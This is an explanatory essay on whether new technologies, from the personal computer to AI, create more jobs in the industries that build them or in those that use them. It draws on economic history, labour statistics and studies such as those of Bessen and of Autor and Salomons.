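# Do new technologies create jobs in the industries that build them or in the industries that use them?

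## What counts as building a technology, and what counts as using it?

A new technology can take work away from some people and create work for others. The new work may be in the industries that build the technology, such as computer manufacturing or AI development, or in the far more numerous industries that use it, such as banking, retail and health care. Economists have tried to compare job creation in these two groups for computers, the internet, industrial robots and now AI. Their answers differ, often because they define builders and users differently.

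Whether new jobs appear among the makers or the users of a technology matters to people whose jobs are at risk. If most appear among the makers, an insurance claims clerk whose work a program can now do would need a job at a software company, a chip plant or an AI laboratory, probably in another town and with different qualifications. If most appear among the users, the clerk's next job may be at the same insurer or a nearby hospital.

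The two groups also differ greatly in size. *The Emerging Digital Economy II* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1999) lists the industries that produce information technology and those that use it. In 1997 the producers employed 4.8 million people and the users employed 42.7 million. These totals do not show which group was adding jobs, but growth of 1 percent among the users would have added as many jobs as growth of almost 9 percent among the producers.

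### The personal computer in four industries

Many firms are not clearly makers or users of a technology, so it helps to sort them into four groups. The personal computer passes through all four, and the department's 1997 figures give a rough idea of scale.

A producing industry makes the technology itself. US companies that designed and assembled computers of all kinds, for example, employed 195,800 people. A supplier industry sells the producing industry its parts, materials, buildings or energy. Semiconductor makers, with 278,100 employees, are the clearest example, although some of their chips went into cars and home appliances. An enabled industry exists to make the technology usable. Examples are publishers of packaged software (229,600 employees), programming firms (321,700) and computer repair shops (57,200). A using industry adopts the technology to make something else. Banks, for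 example, use computers to provide accounts and loans, and banks and other deposit-taking institutions employed about 2 million people.

Most of the difficulty in classification comes from enabled industries, such as software, which would not exist without the computer but buy computers rather than build them. Counting software and computer services as builders adds 1.4 million jobs to that side, seven times as many as computer manufacturing had.

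### A programmer in a bank

The United States, Canada and Mexico sort workplaces into industries using a shared system, the North American Industry Classification System (NAICS). Statistics Canada explains in *Revising the North American Industry Classification (NAICS) Canada 2022 Version 1.0* (2026) that NAICS classifies workplaces, not products, and groups those with similar inputs, labour skills and production processes.

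The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) groups workers into occupations by the work they do and by their skills and training, and it finds many occupations in a large number of industries. For example, a programmer at a bank has a computing occupation in an industry that uses computers, while an accountant at a computer factory has a non-computing occupation in an industry that produces them.

Many people who build technology work outside the industries that produce it. In 1996, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, only a third of people in IT occupations worked in IT-producing industries. Among programmers, 224,000 worked in IT-producing industries, 212,000 in IT-using industries and 132,000 in the rest of the economy. Software developers were still spread across industries in 2024. Of the 1.7 million in the United States, according to BLS's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance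 Analysts, and Testers*, the largest share, 30 percent, worked in computer systems design and related services, while 10 percent worked in finance and insurance and 9 percent for software publishers.

Counts by industry and by occupation can therefore differ widely. About 4.5 million people worked in IT-producing industries in 1996 and 4.3 million held IT occupations, but only 1.4 million did both. The number of Americans who "worked in computing" that year could reasonably be put at 1.4 million, 4.3 million, 4.5 million or, counting everyone in either group, 7.4 million. The choice also affects trends. Cooke (2003), in *Information Technology Workers in the Digital Economy*, found that over two years of the slump that began in 2000, IT-producing industries lost 11 percent of their jobs and IT occupations lost 8 percent.

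Sources disagree about which occupations count as IT work. The Commerce Department's 1999 list had telephone operators and the people who install power lines, which it included because they maintain the infrastructure that electronic commerce runs on. Only about 1.5 million of the 4.3 million workers on the list were computer scientists, engineers, systems analysts and programmers, the "core" of the field. The National Research Council, in *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001), separated IT work, which creates and provides computing capacity, from IT use. It classed computer operators and data-entry workers as IT users, whereas the Commerce Department had counted 291,000 computer operators as IT workers.

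Counting jobs by industry is the better way to compare makers with users, because a bank's customers pay for the programmer it employs. Counting by occupation better shows which skills a technology makes more valuable. The National Research Council linked makers and users by attributing growth in the IT sector to demand from other sectors. It also saw that demand as a cause of growth in IT employment within those other sectors.

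### How far the line can move

No statistical agency defines where a technology's industry ends. *Measuring Employment across the Supply and Output Chain* (BLS, 2021) illustrates the problem with oil and gas. Extraction, drilling and their support services employed about 472,000 Americans in 2019, but including pipelines, refineries, fuel dealers and petrol stations raises the figure to just over 2 million. BLS notes that there is no official guide for creating such groupings.

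The Commerce Department said its 1999 list of IT-producing industries was not an official government list. The list covered industries that produce, process or transmit information goods and services, or that provide the infrastructure for the internet and electronic commerce. This broad definition included telephone companies, radio and television stations, makers of laboratory instruments, and computer wholesalers and retailers. Those wholesalers and retailers employed 444,700 people in 1997, more than twice as many as computer makers.

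The department counted wholesalers because more than half of the wholesale trade in computers came from the manufacturers' own branch offices, so a computer maker's salesperson could be classified as a wholesale worker. That reasoning does not apply to the 115,900 people in computer shops, who fit better among the enabled industries, and it is even weaker for broadcasters. Counting only the makers of computers, storage devices, terminals and office machines would give about 375,000 producing jobs, compared with the department's 4.8 million.

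The department also had to decide how to count industries that both made and used the technology. Computer services, for instance, fell inside business services, which was on the list of users. The department counted such industries once, as producers. This avoids double counting, but it assigns every doubtful case to the producers.

Later lists again changed which industries counted as IT-producing. Cooke used a revised list, based on the newer NAICS codes, and counted 3.54 million IT-producing jobs in 1993, compared with the 1999 report's 3.90 million for the same year. The revised list dropped radio and television stations, which had about 230,000 employees in 1993, and added internet service providers and makers of fibre-optic cable.

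The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, counted 5.9 million IT workers for 2020 in *How the IT Sector Powers the US Economy* (2022). It also cited a Commerce Department figure of 7.8 million for the digital economy, which includes much of online retail. The four-way scheme classes a shop with a website as a using industry, so part of the difference comes from the wider definition counting some users as builders.

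### Jobs gained, jobs lost and people never hired

Even with the line between building and using a technology fixed, a count of new jobs can mislead, because labour markets create and destroy jobs constantly. In the last quarter of 2025, BLS found, private US workplaces that opened or grew added 7,838,000 jobs, while those that closed or shrank shed 7,245,000, a net gain of 593,000. In the following quarter, according to BLS's *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), gains of 7.4 million and losses of 7.3 million almost cancelled out. A claim that a technology "created a million jobs" is a gross figure unless someone has subtracted the jobs it removed.

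These gross figures also leave out changes within a workplace. If a bank office dismisses 20 clerks and hires 20 programmers in the same quarter, its headcount stays the same, so it adds nothing to either total.

The net employment effect of a technology is the number of jobs it creates minus the number it eliminates, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose an insurer with 1,000 staff buys claims software, and five years later it has 100 fewer clerks and 60 more technical staff, a net loss of 40 jobs. That loss alone doesn't show the software's effect, which depends on what happened at similar insurers without the software. If they shrank to 850 staff over the same years because the whole industry was declining, the software left the insurer with 110 more jobs than it would otherwise have had. If they grew to 1,100, it left the insurer with 140 fewer.

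The insurer could also have let 100 clerks retire without replacing them. In that case there are no displaced workers, meaning people who lose their jobs because a technology now does the work, and the loss falls on applicants who never get an offer. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reported an estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The gap came from people never hired, not from layoffs, and AI is a possible cause. Layoff statistics would miss this kind of loss. But the estimate depends on the old trend, so the gap also includes the effects of anything else that changed after the pandemic, such as higher interest rates.

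A count of jobs "linked to" a technology doesn't compare employment with what it would have been without the technology. Nearly every office worker now uses a computer, so on a generous reading nearly all office work is linked to computing, and this would be true even if computers had left the total number of office jobs unchanged. More careful counts have a milder version of this problem. McKinsey's *Five lessons from history on AI, automation, and employment* subtracts displaced jobs from its count for the personal computer, but the jobs it attributes to the computer include call-centre representatives in other industries. Companies answered telephones before they had personal computers, so some of those jobs would presumably exist anyway.

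Researchers usually compare firms, towns or countries that adopted the technology with others that adopted it later or less. This is much better than having no comparison, but it can overstate job growth across an industry. An insurer that adopts early may grow by taking customers from one that does not, so its employment may rise without any increase in total insurance employment.

### AI's producing chain

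AI fits the same four groups, though less neatly than the personal computer did. The producing industry is small and consists of the laboratories that train the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These laboratories rely on many suppliers.

| Activity | Group | What blurs the line |
|---|---|---|
| AI labs | Producing | Some belong to companies that earn most of their money elsewhere |
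| Chip designers and makers | Supplier | They also make chips for phones and cars |
| Server makers | Supplier | Servers also run websites and payrolls |
| Data-centre builders | Supplier | The jobs sit in construction, and most end when the building opens |
| Data-centre operators | Supplier or enabled | They rent computing to labs for training, and to everyone else for running models |
| Power suppliers | Supplier | The same plants serve homes and factories |
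| Data labellers, who write and grade the examples from which models learn | Supplier | Many are contractors, whom surveys of employers can miss |
| Integrators, who fit models into a customer's systems | Enabled | Many do general IT consulting as well |
| Firms that use the models | Using | Some employ their own AI engineers |

The official industry classification is little help in separating the builders in this chain from the users. Data centres fall in a NAICS subsector for computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, so a building full of AI chips and one that hosts small firms' websites can share a category. NAICS is revised every five years. Statistics Canada received a request to review that subsector, partly because of AI, but deferred it to the research agenda for the revision after 2027.

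Large technology companies are also hard to classify because their workplaces do different things. NAICS classifies individual workplaces, and Statistics Canada warns that assigning a large company with many activities to one sector will misrepresent what it does. Alphabet, Google's parent, trains models, designs chips and runs data centres, and it also uses its models to sell advertising. Its employees can belong in any of the four groups, depending on their workplace.

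The number of people working in AI's producing chain therefore depends on how much of each supplier's workforce one assigns to AI. Commerce Department statisticians had the same problem in the 1990s. They counted the whole semiconductor industry because they could not separate the chips that went into computers from those that went into cars. Suppliers' jobs also need to be compared with what their workers would have done without AI, since an electrician who wires a data centre might otherwise have wired a hospital.

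Jobs in the industries that use a technology are even harder to identify. The American Enterprise Institute's *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2025), a collection of papers by economists and data scientists, argues that traditional classifications fail to capture how quickly generative AI is spreading. Its alternatives include models that define an industry by tracking how talent moves. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up with jobs* finds a similar gap in standard data on jobs that emerge from new technologies.

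Counts of the jobs AI creates are most likely to miss AI-specific jobs (those that would not exist without AI) outside AI companies. If a hospital hires someone to check a model's readings of X-rays, the job is recorded as hospital employment, so a count of jobs at AI companies and their suppliers leaves it out.

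## Can the makers of a labour-saving machine employ as many people as it displaces?

Building labour-saving machines can create jobs, but the makers usually can't employ as many people as their machines displace, because a machine that took as much labour to build as it saved would cost too much to buy. If they could, a new technology would only move work from the industries that use it to the industries that build it.

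### Ricardo, Marx and the theory of compensation

Many early nineteenth-century economists were optimistic about machinery. McCulloch, a Scottish economist, wrote in an 1830 textbook that better machines sometimes force workers to change jobs but have "no Tendency to lessen" the demand for labour. Marx attacked this view in *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital* (1867). He took McCulloch, James Mill, Nassau Senior and others to believe that a machine always frees enough capital to employ the workers it displaces.

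The English economist David Ricardo once shared this optimism. He reasoned that if a better machine quadrupled the output of stockings while demand only doubled, the stocking trade would dismiss some workers. But the capital that had employed them would still exist, and its owners would use it to make something else. Ricardo withdrew this opinion in a chapter he added to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, and he gave a numerical example to show why.

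An employer spends £13,000 a year on wages, and his workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, leaving him a profit of £2,000. One year he sets half of them to build a machine. He still pays £13,000 in wages, so nobody loses a job that year. But the other half produce only £7,500 worth of necessities. After he takes his usual £2,000, he has £5,500 left for the next year's wages, 58 percent less than before, so he has to dismiss most of his workers. He is no worse off himself, since his profit is the same and he owns a machine worth £7,500.

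The example assumes that an employer can hire only as many people as his existing stock of necessities will support, which few economists would now accept. Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), also objected that the harm came from the expense of building the machine, not from its productive powers. If the employer paid for it out of his profits, by using workers who had been making goods for his own consumption, the fund for wages would not shrink. Ricardo had already granted much of this. He wrote that inventions usually arrive gradually and absorb new savings, and that cheaper goods would help capitalists to save more and eventually hire more. These objections don't undermine his point about timing, that employment looks healthy while workers are building the machine and the loss appears only when they finish.

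In Marx's example, a carpet factory employs 100 workers at £30 a year each. The owner dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 he saves in wages on machinery, so he has no money left to hire anyone else. If the machinery had cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would have paid the wages of at most 16 of the 50 dismissed workers.

Marx accepted that building the machinery might create jobs for mechanics, but he expected fewer than the carpet-makers lost. The £1,500 that had all gone on the carpet-makers' wages now had to cover the machine builder's materials and profit as well as the mechanics' wages. The machinery would also last for years, so to keep the mechanics employed, he wrote, "one carpet manufacturer after another must displace workmen by machines." The dismissed workers would also buy less, which could put people out of work in the trades that had supplied them.

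### The cost argument

This reasoning doesn't depend on the rest of Marx's economics. A firm that wants to save labour buys a machine only if it costs less than the wages it saves. Part of the price pays the people who make the machine and its parts, and the rest goes to profit, interest and rent. The makers must therefore earn less in total than the displaced workers lose. Unless the makers earn much less per head, there must also be fewer of them.

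Three ratios determine how many fewer:

*makers' jobs per displaced worker = (share of the price that becomes wages) × (price ÷ wages saved) × (displaced worker's pay ÷ maker's pay)*

Suppose a machine costs $300,000, lasts ten years and replaces one worker who earns $50,000 a year. It saves $500,000 in wages, so it is worth buying, leaving aside interest and running costs. Suppose also that 60 percent of the price, or $180,000, goes to wages for people who earn $75,000 a year, including the suppliers' staff. Building each machine then takes 2.4 years of one person's work. Spread over the machine's ten-year life, that is 0.24 of a job, compared with the one job it replaces. The formula gives the same answer: 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.24.

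The maker cannot close the gap by charging more. Even at $500,000, the highest price at which the buyer breaks even, each sale supports only 0.4 of a job at the maker. Many buyers also want their money back long before the machine wears out. A buyer who insists on recovering the price within three years will pay no more than $150,000, which supports 0.12 of a job.

Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz (2026), in their research review *New Technologies and Employment*, give two reasons why makers may employ even fewer people. Machine makers adopt labour-saving machines themselves, so the labour needed to build each machine tends to fall. New machines also often replace old ones, which they consider the most common case. They conclude that the makers then gain no jobs to offset those lost, though this seems too strong where the new machine costs more than an ordinary replacement. If the buyer in the example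 would otherwise have spent $100,000 on a simpler machine, the makers gain $200,000 of extra business and 0.16 of a job a year.

### The years of installation and the years after

The makers' work on a machine ends once it is built, but the displaced worker's job is gone for as long as the machine runs. Early in a technology's life, the makers can therefore outnumber the people it has displaced. The table continues the example, with firms installing 100 machines a year.

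| Year | Makers at work | Jobs displaced | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 100 | +140 |
| 2 | 240 | 200 | +40 |
| 3 | 240 | 300 | −60 |
| 5 | 240 | 500 | −260 |
| 10 | 240 | 1,000 | −760 |
| 15 | 240 | 1,000 | −760 |

A study of the first two years would find that the machine had created more jobs than it removed. From year three, it has removed more than it created, and the gap widens until year ten. After that, old machines wear out as fast as new ones arrive, so the totals stay at 240 jobs making the machines and 1,000 jobs lost.

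Steady installation also makes jobs at the makers more stable. If firms wanted all 1,000 machines within two years, the makers would need 1,200 people in each of those years and would then have no orders until year eleven, when the first machines wore out. Many of the jobs in building data centres are temporary for the same reason.

### Exceptions to the argument

Exports can reverse the result for one country, because the makers' jobs are at home while some of the displaced workers are abroad. In the example, a country that exported a little more than three machines for every one it installed would have 1,000 makers instead of 240, enough to match the 1,000 workers displaced at home. The result for the world as a whole does not change, because the importing countries have displaced workers and no makers. Ricardo used a related point to argue against discouraging machinery. If a country keeps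 machines out, he said, its capital may go abroad and employ nobody at home.

Low pay among the makers can also reverse the result, but only for the number of jobs. In the example, there would be as many makers as displaced workers if the makers earned $18,000 a year, or 36 percent of a displaced worker's pay. Pay could be that low if the factories were in a much poorer country, but the new jobs would then be out of reach of the displaced workers. Even so, the makers would earn a total of $180,000 for each machine, while the displaced workers would lose $500,000.

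Growth in sales only delays the loss. If firms installed 20 percent more machines each year, there would eventually be 48 makers for every 100 displaced workers, twice as many as with constant sales. To keep the numbers equal, sales would have to grow by about 71 percent every year, rising from 100 machines a year to more than 20,000 within a decade. Such growth must end when firms run out of jobs to mechanise, and the ratio then falls back to 24 per 100. An investment boom in which buyers pay more for machines than they save can also support extra makers for a while, but the buyers lose money and eventually stop.

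The argument does not apply to a machine that does work nobody was doing before. Wage savings don't limit its price, and it displaces no one, so every job in making it is a gain. Many technologies do both existing work and new work. In the example, the number of makers would equal the number of workers displaced if 24 of every 100 machines each replaced a worker and the other 76 did new work.

Economists call a new good or service a product innovation, and a cheaper way of making an existing one a process innovation. Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz cite the car and the personal computer as new products that clearly created jobs. But new products can also replace old ones, as smartphones replaced cameras, music players and fax machines. One firm's new product may also be another firm's labour-saving process. For example, an AI program can create work for data scientists at the company that sells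 it and replace clerks at the bank that buys it.

Marx also accepted that machinery created new industries, but he thought them small. From the 1861 census of England and Wales he counted 94,145 people in gas, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways, about 1.2 percent of a working population he put at 8 million. Three-quarters of them worked for the railways, so even this total mixes the makers of a new technology with its users. The count was also early, so it is weak evidence of how many people such industries employ once they mature.

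Finally, the cost argument assumes that the buyers' output stays the same. Marx stated this condition and did not expect it to hold. He imagined power looms weaving 400,000 yards of cloth with fewer weavers than 100,000 yards had needed by hand. Weaving more cloth takes more looms, and the extra looms displace nobody. For the makers in the example to employ as many people as their machines displaced, the machines would have to do 4.2 times the work that people had done by hand. Falling prices sometimes raise output that much, but they then usually create jobs in the using industry as well.

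### A test on European industries

Dosi, Piva and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on industry data in *Embodied and disembodied technological change*. They began with a model of an economy in which upstream industries make machines and software and spend part of their sales revenue on research. Downstream industries buy the machines, so an improved upstream product gives them a labour-saving process.

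In the model, upstream industries hire researchers as their sales grow, and production workers as orders for machines rise. They also become more efficient at building machines, which limits the number of production workers they need. When a downstream industry wants to produce more than its present equipment allows, it adds machines and hires people to work with them. When a new machine would save enough wages to repay its price within a set number of years, the industry scraps an old one and needs fewer people for the same output. The model therefore predicts that research creates jobs upstream, while downstream investment creates jobs when it expands capacity and removes them when it replaces old equipment.

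The data covered 19 European countries from 1998 to 2016. The upstream group had 170 country-industry pairs, such as machinery or computer programming in Austria, and the downstream group had 297, including food, car making, retail, hotels and banking. The economists related employment in each pair to the previous year's employment, to output and labour costs, and to the previous year's research spending (upstream) or investment (downstream). Because they had no direct record of which machines replaced old ones, they counted investment up to the value of that year's depreciation as replacement and anything above it as expansion.

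The study's draft and published versions differ on how firm the results are. The June 2019 draft (Dosi, Piva and colleagues, 2019, *Embodied and Disembodied Technological Change*) found statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance) job gains from research and expansion, but no significant loss from replacement in its preferred estimate. The published article, which is more reliable, called the gains "barely significant" and the loss from replacement "highly significant". The effect sizes in the last column of the table come from the revised manuscript, Vivarelli, Dosi and colleagues (2019), which has the same abstract as the published article.

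| A 10 percent rise in | Change in jobs, June 2019 draft | Change in jobs, revised manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending, upstream | +0.08 percent | +0.10 percent, barely significant |
| Expansion investment, downstream | +0.04 percent | +0.05 percent, barely significant |
| Replacement investment, downstream | −0.04 percent, not significant | −0.61 percent, highly significant |

The average upstream industry in the data employed about 81,000 people and the average downstream industry about 184,000. At those sizes, 10 percent more research spending goes with roughly 85 more jobs upstream, and 10 percent more replacement investment with roughly 1,100 fewer jobs downstream. In the average industry, 10 percent of replacement investment is almost three times as much money as 10 percent of research spending, but that explains only part of the difference in jobs.

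The large loss from replacement depends on the statistical method. The draft and the revised manuscript both use 3,349 downstream observations, but the revision's preferred estimate of the loss is sixteen times as large. The newer method allows for firms deciding on hiring and investment together, which is a good reason to prefer it. But a simpler method in the revision, which follows each industry over time, still gives a loss close to zero.

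The study also can't show whether the makers of particular machines hired as many people as those machines displaced. The research figure holds upstream output constant, so it leaves out most of the jobs in building more machines. Those jobs appear in a separate estimate, in which 10 percent more output goes with about 1 percent more employment upstream. The replacement figure holds downstream output constant, so it excludes any jobs created when cheaper production raises sales. The economists acknowledged that their analysis only partly captures new demand, and that the recession after 2008 and growing international competition may have worsened the losses from replacement.

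The two groups also match makers and users only roughly. The upstream group includes drug companies and telephone networks, which sell much of their output to households, and the car industry is downstream although it also makes vans and lorries for other firms.

Piva and Vivarelli (2017), in *Technological Change and Employment*, also found that research spending created jobs while investment in equipment removed them, using data on 11 European countries from 1998 to 2011. Both of them co-wrote the later study, which covers many of the same years, so this is not an independent check.

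A study of Spanish manufacturing from 2005 to 2015 links makers and users more directly, using tables of what each industry buys from the others. According to Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz, it found that when supplying industries introduced new products, the industries that bought from them employed fewer people, mainly fewer low-skilled workers. They also describe an earlier comparison of Italy and the United States between 1960 and 1988, which found that falling prices did more than any other mechanism to restore jobs lost to new technology in both countries.

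## How do jobs arise in the industries that use a technology?

An industry that adopts a labour-saving machine loses jobs directly, but the machine can also lead to new jobs in four ways, none of which depends on its makers hiring anyone. The industry may cut its prices and sell more. Businesses that buy from the industry may get cheaper inputs and expand. People who pay less or earn more may spend the difference on other things. And people may take on tasks that nobody did before.

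### The tasks that people lose

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, treat production as a range of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, marketing and transport. In their model, firms give each task to the machine or group of workers that does it at the lowest cost. Automation makes machines better at some of the workers' tasks, so those tasks move to machines. This doesn't have to cause immediate job losses, because the firm may move people to other tasks or hire fewer new workers. But displaced workers then compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes down wages for those tasks too.

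How much a machine saves matters as much as how many tasks it takes over. Suppose a task costs a firm $100 in wages. A machine that does it for $95 displaces the same worker as one that does it for $50, but the first leaves $5 for lower prices or higher incomes, while the second leaves $50. By the cost argument, the more expensive machine creates more work for its makers, so jobs at the makers and jobs elsewhere partly compete for the same money.

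Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that between 1980 and 2016 automation raised US productivity by only 3.4 percent in total and lowered the real wages of men who had not finished high school by 8.8 percent. These estimates depend on the assumptions of a model of the whole economy, but they show how automation can displace many people while reducing costs too little to create much work elsewhere.

### Lower prices and higher sales

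James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, worked out when lower prices save an industry's jobs. In the model that Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses, labour is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on every saving, so the price falls in step with productivity. The result depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one percent:

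*jobs afterwards = jobs before × (productivity afterwards ÷ productivity before)^(elasticity − 1)*

The table shows what happens when each worker produces 20 percent more.

| Demand elasticity | Price | Sales | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −17 percent | +10 percent | −9 percent |
| 1 | −17 percent | +20 percent | No change |
| 2 | −17 percent | +44 percent | +20 percent |

In this model, the whole price goes to wages, so the number of jobs equals customers' total spending on the product divided by the wage. Jobs therefore grow only if customers spend more in total when the price falls.

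Real industries also pay for machines and materials, so a rise in output per worker lowers their prices less than it would if wages were their only cost. If wages are 30 percent of costs, a 20 percent rise in output per worker lowers the price by only 5 percent. Sales would still have to rise by 20 percent to keep everyone employed, which requires a price elasticity of demand of about 3.6. Firms with little competition may also keep part of the saving as profit. Even if wages were the only cost, firms that passed on about half the saving would need an elasticity of about 2 to keep the number of jobs unchanged.

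The formula also assumes that people still do part of the work. If a machine does all of it, extra sales create no jobs in production. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. He expected most automation by AI over the next ten or twenty years to be partial too, but thought AI might later replace people completely in many more occupations.

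### Why cloth, steel and cars gained jobs and then lost them

With power looms, weaving a yard of cloth eventually took only a fiftieth of the labour it had once needed, but factories employed more weavers as the nineteenth century went on. Output per worker in American cotton mills rose almost thirtyfold over the century, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. The steel and car industries also added jobs for decades while their productivity rose.

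These industries later lost workers. The number of production workers making cotton and synthetic cloth in the United States fell from more than 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. In steel, it fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000 over the same period.

In *Automation and jobs*, Bessen attributes the shift from job growth to job decline in textiles and steel to a change in how customers responded to lower prices. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothes, so there was a large unmet need for cheaper cloth. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets and bought little more when prices fell further. Faster automation does not explain the shift, he argues, because productivity in both industries grew at similar rates in the years of growth and the years of decline.

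Suppose the values of households' uses for cloth are spread evenly from nothing to $10 a yard, and households buy cloth for every use worth more than its price. At $8 a yard, they buy cloth for 20 percent of the uses. A 10 percent price cut, to $7.20, raises that to 28 percent, so sales grow by 40 percent and jobs by 26 percent. At $2, they already buy cloth for 80 percent of the uses. Another 10 percent cut raises that to only 82 percent, so sales grow by 2.5 percent and jobs fall by 8 percent. Employment peaks when the price is $5. Bessen proved that demand is also elastic at high prices and inelastic at low ones under several other common distributions of these values, including the bell curve.

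His estimates for the three industries fit this pattern.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen calls these estimates "very rough". His model tracks employment in all three industries well, but actual employment fell below its predictions in steel after 1982 and in textiles after 1995, when imports took much of the market. Three manufacturing industries are also a small sample from which to predict what will happen in insurance or medicine. It is also hard to tell where an industry is on the curve until afterwards. Automation can add jobs for a century in an industry whose product has large unmet demand, but it cuts them at once if people already have enough of the product.

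### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists often cite the cash machine as a technology that did not eliminate the jobs it seemed to threaten. American banks began to install cash machines in the 1970s, and the number grew quickly from the mid-1990s to more than 400,000. The machines took over much of the work of bank tellers. According to Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, the average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and only 13 in 2004. But branches had become cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 percent to win customers. Tellers also spent less time handling cash and more time selling loans and other services.

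With 35 percent fewer tellers in each branch and 43 percent more branches, urban branches would have had about 7 percent fewer tellers in total, so the extra branches made up for most of the loss. The national number of tellers nevertheless did not fall. Cash machines were only one reason for the new branches. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026), pointed out that deregulation had also allowed banks to open more of them.

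The number of bank tellers fell by nearly 30 percent after 2010, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* counts 339,200 tellers in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035.

Oks attributes the decline in teller jobs to mobile banking. Cash machines had spread across the country long before the decline began, whereas smartphones arrived just before it and let customers deposit cheques and check balances without visiting a branch. The share of customers who banked mainly at branches fell from 36 percent in 2007 to 9 percent in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The timing supports Oks's explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects newer cash machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

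Weaving jobs declined once lower prices no longer led people to buy much more cloth, whereas teller jobs declined because customers who still had uses for banking found a close substitute for the branch. Bessen's model assumes either that a product has no close substitutes or that their prices change little, so it can't predict a reversal of this kind. An industry that gains jobs from one technology can lose them to the next, even while demand for its service is growing.

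### Cheaper inputs and spending elsewhere

Many industries sell mainly to other businesses. If a telephone company becomes more productive and cuts its charges, the shops, banks and hauliers that use its lines have lower costs. They can cut their own prices, sell more and hire more people, even if they have adopted no new technology themselves.

Productivity gains do not help suppliers in the same way. Suppose a furniture maker becomes 10 percent more productive, so each table needs less wood and sells for less. If the lower price raises sales by about 10 percent, the furniture maker orders about as much wood as before, and the number of jobs at the sawmill stays the same.

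Households also gain from lower prices. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, customers who used to spend $100 on the product now spend about $91, which leaves them $9 for other things. The industry loses 9 percent of its jobs. If people spend the $9 on goods and services whose price also goes entirely to wages, at the same rate of pay, the rest of the economy gains as many jobs as the industry lost. This is the modern form of the theory of compensation that Marx attacked. The new jobs don't fully replace the lost ones when people save the money, spend it on imports, or buy things that need little labour. The theory also assumes that lower costs reach households as lower prices. If a firm's owners keep the gain as profit, the number of new jobs depends on what they do with it.

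### Estimates from 19 countries

Autor and Salomons (2018), in *Is Automation Labor Share–Displacing*, tried to measure all of these effects except new tasks. Their data covered 28 industries in 19 developed countries from 1970 to 2007. They had no direct measure of automation, so they used growth in total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output growth that does not come from using more labour and capital. TFP rises when firms automate, but also when they improve products or organise work better.

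TFP is calculated partly from employment, which could create a false link between the two. Autor and Salomons therefore measured an industry's progress in one country by its average TFP growth in the other countries. For German car making, for example, they used the average for car making elsewhere. They related employment in each industry to its own productivity growth in the current year and the previous five, and to productivity growth among its suppliers and customers. They also estimated how much employment in each industry rises when the rest of the economy grows.

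| Effect of productivity growth | Change in total employment per year | Over 37 years |
|---|---|---|
| In the industry where it occurs | −0.22 percent | −8 percent |
| In industries that buy from it | +0.35 percent | +13 percent |
| In industries that supply it | +0.05 percent | +2 percent |
| Through higher total income | +0.30 percent | +11 percent |
| Net effect | +0.48 percent | +18 percent |

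The first row already includes the jobs that an industry gains by cutting its prices and selling more. Output rose in industries with faster productivity growth, but not by enough to keep all their workers. In Bessen's formula, the loss corresponds to a demand elasticity of roughly 0.6, which is closer to the elasticity in his mature industries than in his young ones. The gains in supplying industries were too small to distinguish from chance.

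The group of industries that includes computer and chip makers had the fastest productivity growth of all 28 groups, at about 4.5 percent a year. Its total working hours fell slightly, but its productivity growth was one of the larger sources of jobs elsewhere. Communications, wholesale trade, finance and transport also created many jobs in other industries, because so many businesses buy from them. In health and social work, hours rose by almost 3 percent a year while measured productivity fell.

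However, faster productivity growth lowered labour's share in the industry where it occurred, and none of the other effects raised it again. Labour's share is the part of an industry's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) that goes to workers. Autor and Salomons estimated that productivity growth reduced it by about 6 percentage points between 1970 and 2007, from an average of about 67 percent. Employment can rise while labour's share falls if output grows faster than total pay. The estimates do not explain why the share rose in the 1970s or why it fell faster after 2000.

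### Does productivity growth measure automation?

In comments published with the study, the economist John Haltiwanger questioned whether TFP measures innovation. In the US data, 45 percent of the 28 industries had lower TFP in 2007 than in 1970. Few of them can have lost technical knowledge, so the figures must also reflect factors such as measurement errors, regulation and mines running out of easily reached ore. Haltiwanger also noted that productivity may fall while new firms experiment with an invention and rise only years later, so a five-year window may be too short.

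Autor and Salomons partly checked the measure with patents. Industries with more patents had faster TFP growth and, less clearly, lower employment. This supports the loss in the first row of the table, but they did not repeat the check for the gains elsewhere.

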